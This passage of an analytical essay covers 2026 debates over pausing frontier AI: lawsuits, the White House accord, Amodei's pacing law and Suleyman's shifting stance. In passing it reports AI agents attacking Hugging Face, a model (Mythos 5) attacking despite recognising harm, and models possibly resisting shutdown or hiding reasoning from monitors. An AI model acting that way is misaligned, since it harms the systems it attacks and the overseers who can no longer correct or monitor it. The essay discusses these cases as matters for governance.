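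Antitrust law is an obstacle even where the companies are willing, because competitors who agree to hold back their products deprive customers of the benefit of competition and risk breaking the law. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements of support seem weak evidence of a cartel, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more definite.

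*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and maintains that companies can hold safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. These opponents are probably right about most of what Amodei proposed, since a company needs no waiver to admit evaluators or delay its own model. Antitrust problems arise when rivals agree on how fast to develop AI, and Congress could avoid them by setting the limits itself.

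A lawsuit filed on 12 November asks a court for something much closer to a pause. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge could order a halt, but it would be surprising if a court stopped an entire field of research on this basis. Within two months of this suit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also sued for wanting to slow down.

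### What companies and governments have adopted

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei published his plan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

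The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone trains a model, which helps explain how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That comparison is generous, because an auditor can check a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

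Companies kept releasing new models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. These releases show that support for pacing had not yet made much difference to customers. They don't rule out a slowdown, because the companies may have done much of the training before September.

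Governments have done less than the companies. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These rules are the nearest thing to a government limit on training. They may slow Chinese developers, but they do not restrict American ones.

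The strongest proposal so far came on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it, not only before release. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block its training as well as its release. Once a model crossed certain thresholds of ability, its developer could not continue without matching gains in safety and security. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

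In the same essay Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet a regulator with these powers could order any frontier developer to halt. His proposal therefore comes close to meeting the fair test of Suleyman's forecast, which is whether someone with power over frontier development has proposed a halt that covers several companies on stated terms. It falls short because Amodei offered only what he called an early outline, and because he can impose a halt on Anthropic but not on its competitors.

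Amodei did impose some limits on Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Häggström found this so inadequate that he raised the speed limit in his analogy of driving in fog from 50 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks at most. On the same assumption, the legally required wait that Amodei wants would add between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two he had asked for in September. His critics therefore have more reason to attack the voluntary limit than the proposed law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports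 that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI also called for guardrails. Parekh adds that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments.

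Amodei does not call the postponement a pause, but it is a small one, since a frontier company has put off training its most advanced model for a time. Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Anthropic mainly risks its competitive position, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and a competitor that keeps training during those six weeks could make up a large part of the gap.

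## How did Suleyman's own position change?

In March 2024, four months after Bletchley, Suleyman left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, which includes the Copilot assistant. He had asked regulators to start with the big companies, and Microsoft is one of the biggest. Most of Inflection's staff went with him, and Inflection stopped building frontier models and turned to AI tools for businesses.

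Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and the deal between the two companies put clear limits on what Suleyman could build at Microsoft, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

### Five to ten years, again

Suleyman's view of present harm barely changed in the first two years. By the summer of 2024 he was saying that AI had so far produced "very, very few downsides", according to the technology site Fudzilla. He thought autonomous models might become dangerous within five to ten years and wanted people to start discussing the problem immediately.

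That December, according to Windows Central, he told the Verge that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all tasks, might arrive within five to seven years. He did not think Nvidia's GB200 chips could produce it.

In December 2025, he gave Bloomberg much the same answer as in 2024. According to a summary by the news site Dataconomy, he saw no evidence of large-scale harm, or of systems that improved themselves or operated autonomously. He said models might begin to set their own goals, improve their own code and act alone within five to ten years. He recommended transparency, audits and government involvement.

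| When he spoke | What he expected | How far off | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomy becomes a pressing danger | About ten years | 2033 |
| November 2023 | A pause might need serious consideration | About five years | 2028 |
| Mid-2024 | Autonomous models may be dangerous | Five to ten years | 2029–2034 |
| December 2024 | AGI | Five to seven years | 2029–2031 |
| December 2025 | Models set goals, improve their code and act alone | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |

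Suleyman's two five-to-ten-year estimates were about a year and a half apart, so the predicted dates moved later by the same amount. However, the middle of the later range is about 2033, the year his "decade timeframe" of 2023 implied. Journalists paraphrased both ranges, so his own words may have been more careful.

It is still odd that the range did not shorten, because progress had sped up since the spring of 2024. That should have brought the danger nearer, unless Suleyman had expected the acceleration all along. More likely, "five to ten years" was his usual way of saying "not soon, but within my career", as he had more or less told Wiblin in 2023. If so, the range is of little use to anyone deciding when to act.

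### Humanist superintelligence

In 2023 Suleyman said that Inflection was not trying to build superintelligence. On 6 November 2025, once Microsoft no longer had to rely on OpenAI, he formed a team there to build it, though he called the goal "humanist superintelligence". He explained in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that he meant very capable systems that stay under human control, have limited autonomy and mostly work on particular problems. His main example was medicine. He wrote that Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors managed about 20 per cent.

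He argues for this approach on the grounds that a narrow system, such as one that only diagnoses disease, should be easier to contain than one that can do anything, so the world could have most of the benefits without the worst risks. That is plausible for medicine, but in the same essay he promised everyone a companion to help with learning, work and the strains of daily life, which would be a very general product.

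By September 2026, Microsoft's range of models also included a reasoning model and a coding model. Suleyman told Herrera that a model able to write code "can create all kinds of applications and systems", which is not a narrow ability.

The essay was also much gloomier about control than anything he had said at Bletchley. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer on how to guarantee that superintelligence would be safe. He described a collective action problem, in which developers who cared less about safety might move faster than those who cared more. He proposed co-ordination between companies and governments and a discussion of laws and limits, but he did not ask for a pause.

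Suleyman had become less confident that anyone could control superintelligence when he set out to build a version of it. The change in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI probably explains the timing better than any change of mind about the danger. He kept one part of his position from 2023, when he had said he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement. The new programme was to have "real restrictions on autonomy", though he did not specify them.

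### A promise to stop

The following month he made a promise that came closer to a pause. In an interview reported in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". He called this "kind of a novel position in the industry".

Suleyman's promise wasn't very novel, since Anthropic had committed in 2023 to conditional halts and had not yet dropped them. Anthropic had also specified its conditions, whereas Suleyman did not say what would count as the potential to run away or who would decide. If a system has that potential whenever nobody can guarantee its safety, his own essay implies that Microsoft should not build a general superintelligence at all. If engineers must first see the system trying to escape, the promise may take effect too late.

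He sounded more alarmed at the end of December, when he was guest editor of *Today*, the BBC's morning news programme. He said anyone who was not "a little bit afraid" was not paying attention, according to The Independent's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman warns against ‘uncontrollable’ AI*. He thought a machine that could beat people at every task would "almost certainly not be controllable", yet some people in the industry wanted to build one.

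The combination of self-improvement, goal-setting and complete autonomy looked uncontrollable to him. These were essentially the warning signs he had given 80,000 Hours in 2023, but he now wanted a stricter response to them. He told the BBC that developers of any future system should be able to "provably contain and secure and align it", as The National (2025) reported. Nobody can currently prove this about a frontier model, so a regulator who took him literally would have to stop a great deal of work. He presented this requirement as a principle for future design and did not say that work should stop until someone had met it.

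His alarm on the BBC doesn't contradict his calm in the Bloomberg interview, because he could believe that no such system existed and that companies were trying to build one. But the two audiences heard very different messages within a month, much as different audiences had in 2023.

### September 2026

Nine months later he had stopped talking about five to ten years. "Now's the time for coordination", he told Herrera on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his plan to slow the industry. He meant that companies should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties".

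Suleyman's sense of urgency had changed far more than his policy. His request for disclosure was modest for such an urgent moment, and Inflection had agreed to something similar at Bletchley. Disclosure would help outsiders judge when a slowdown was necessary, and no slowdown could work without it, but a company could disclose everything and continue without slowing down.

Suleyman also declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had hinted at. Six companies signed the White House accord two weeks later, but Microsoft was not one of them. Its absence is weak evidence about his views, since Trump may not have invited Microsoft and Suleyman does not run the whole company.

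When asked about the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, Suleyman said it was "not really a helpful frame". He didn't give a lower number or a reason to think Hubinger's was too high. He had taken the possibility seriously in 2023, so he was probably repeating the tactical objection to discussing extinction in public that he had made to Wiblin.

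On the day of the interview, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and asked for public comment. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it sets out a chain of command and forbids models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning.

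These are sensible rules, and the one about reasoning matters most because people who monitor a model often rely on reading how it reached a decision. But a model may not follow a written rule, and Mythos 5 often attacked even where it could recognise the harm. The code covers how Microsoft's models behave, but not how fast the company may train them.

### The "silicon species"

Later that week Suleyman attacked Anthropic by name in a personal essay and on the BBC. In the Bloomberg interview the previous December, he had said he did not want to judge how his rivals operated. But he was already criticising Anthropic by June 2026, when he objected on the podcast *Decoder* to how the company talked about Claude (episode listed in Metacast's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, 2026).

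Suleyman argued that companies should not design AI systems that can set their own goals and acquire money or assets. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reported his view that doing so would be "seeding a new silicon species" that might compete with people for resources. He wanted an urgent public debate and warned of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization" a few days after calling Hubinger's estimate unhelpful.

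Suleyman thought Anthropic was making the danger worse by training Claude as if it were an ethical person. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "AIs are not conscious". He developed the argument in December at a conference covered in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that only a creature with a biological pain network can suffer, and that a model that first considers how it feels about an instruction would be much harder to control.

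Suleyman's worry about control is reasonable even if he is wrong about pain, because a model with no feelings could still resist being switched off if its training had taught it to act as though it had interests. He more or less assumes his conclusion about pain by making biology a requirement for it. He is also less convincing about Anthropic's share of the blame than about control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

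### Has he called for a pause?

As of early December 2026, Suleyman does not appear to have called for a pause. He came closest on 30 November, when he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". According to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he meant that AI companies in general should stop developing models they cannot reliably control. A year earlier, he had promised this only for Microsoft.

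Whether this amounts to a pause depends on how well anyone can control the models companies are building now. The incidents of July give some support to the view that nobody can do so reliably, and someone who holds that view could take his sentence as a demand to stop immediately. Suleyman did not draw that conclusion. He did not set a threshold or say who would judge whether a model met it, so each company could decide that its own models passed. The law Amodei outlined on the same day would take that decision away from the company.

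On 7 December, at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco, Suleyman said that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". He also said Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the frontier because being at the very front cost too much. Staying slightly behind has some value for safety, since Microsoft can learn from other companies' accidents before its own models are capable of the same ones. But this depends on other companies going first, and it does nothing to slow them down.

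He expected models to surpass people at many or most digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. This was slightly more cautious than his February forecast in the Financial Times that most computer work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. He added that training runs using 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would mean 10^29. The thousandfold growth he had predicted in 2023 was still to come, and he spoke of it as something nobody would prevent, although he had written a book about keeping the ability to stop.

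### Did his position suit his employers?

A developer benefits from promising restraint later, because it can sound responsible while it keeps building and then set a new date when the first one arrives. Suleyman's long run of five- and ten-year estimates fits well with the suspicion of such a motive, as does his criticism of Anthropic, which competes with Microsoft for customers.

Some critics in 2023 also complained that Inflection had no plan for misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, and did not seem to realise it needed one. The company's safety policy of that October only partly addressed this complaint, because it included no promise to stop training. Suleyman's belief that autonomy was a decade away may explain the omission, but it does not excuse a company with such ambitious plans for larger models. By November 2025 he had conceded much of the critics'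 case, writing that nobody knew how to guarantee control.

His defenders can point to his support in 2023 for licensing self-improving AI. Microsoft, which he had not yet joined, also backed a co-ordinated global licensing regime for frontier models in its response to the Bletchley summit, according to AGORA's summary, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. But large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones, so supporting licensing is weak evidence of a willingness to sacrifice commercial interests.

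His signature on the 2023 statement about extinction is better evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't show that he was willing to give anything up, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. He also admitted in 2023 that he had a conflict of interest in warning about open models, because his company sold access to a closed one. The conflict remained, but a purely cynical executive would have had little reason to mention it.

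Self-interest also doesn't explain what Suleyman did in 2026. A company two or three months behind would probably gain from a halt that stopped the leaders first, and he could have joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei with little downside. Instead, he asked for disclosure. He may have doubted that a slowdown would work, or Microsoft, which sells computing power to other AI developers, may have had more to lose from one than its position behind the leaders suggests.
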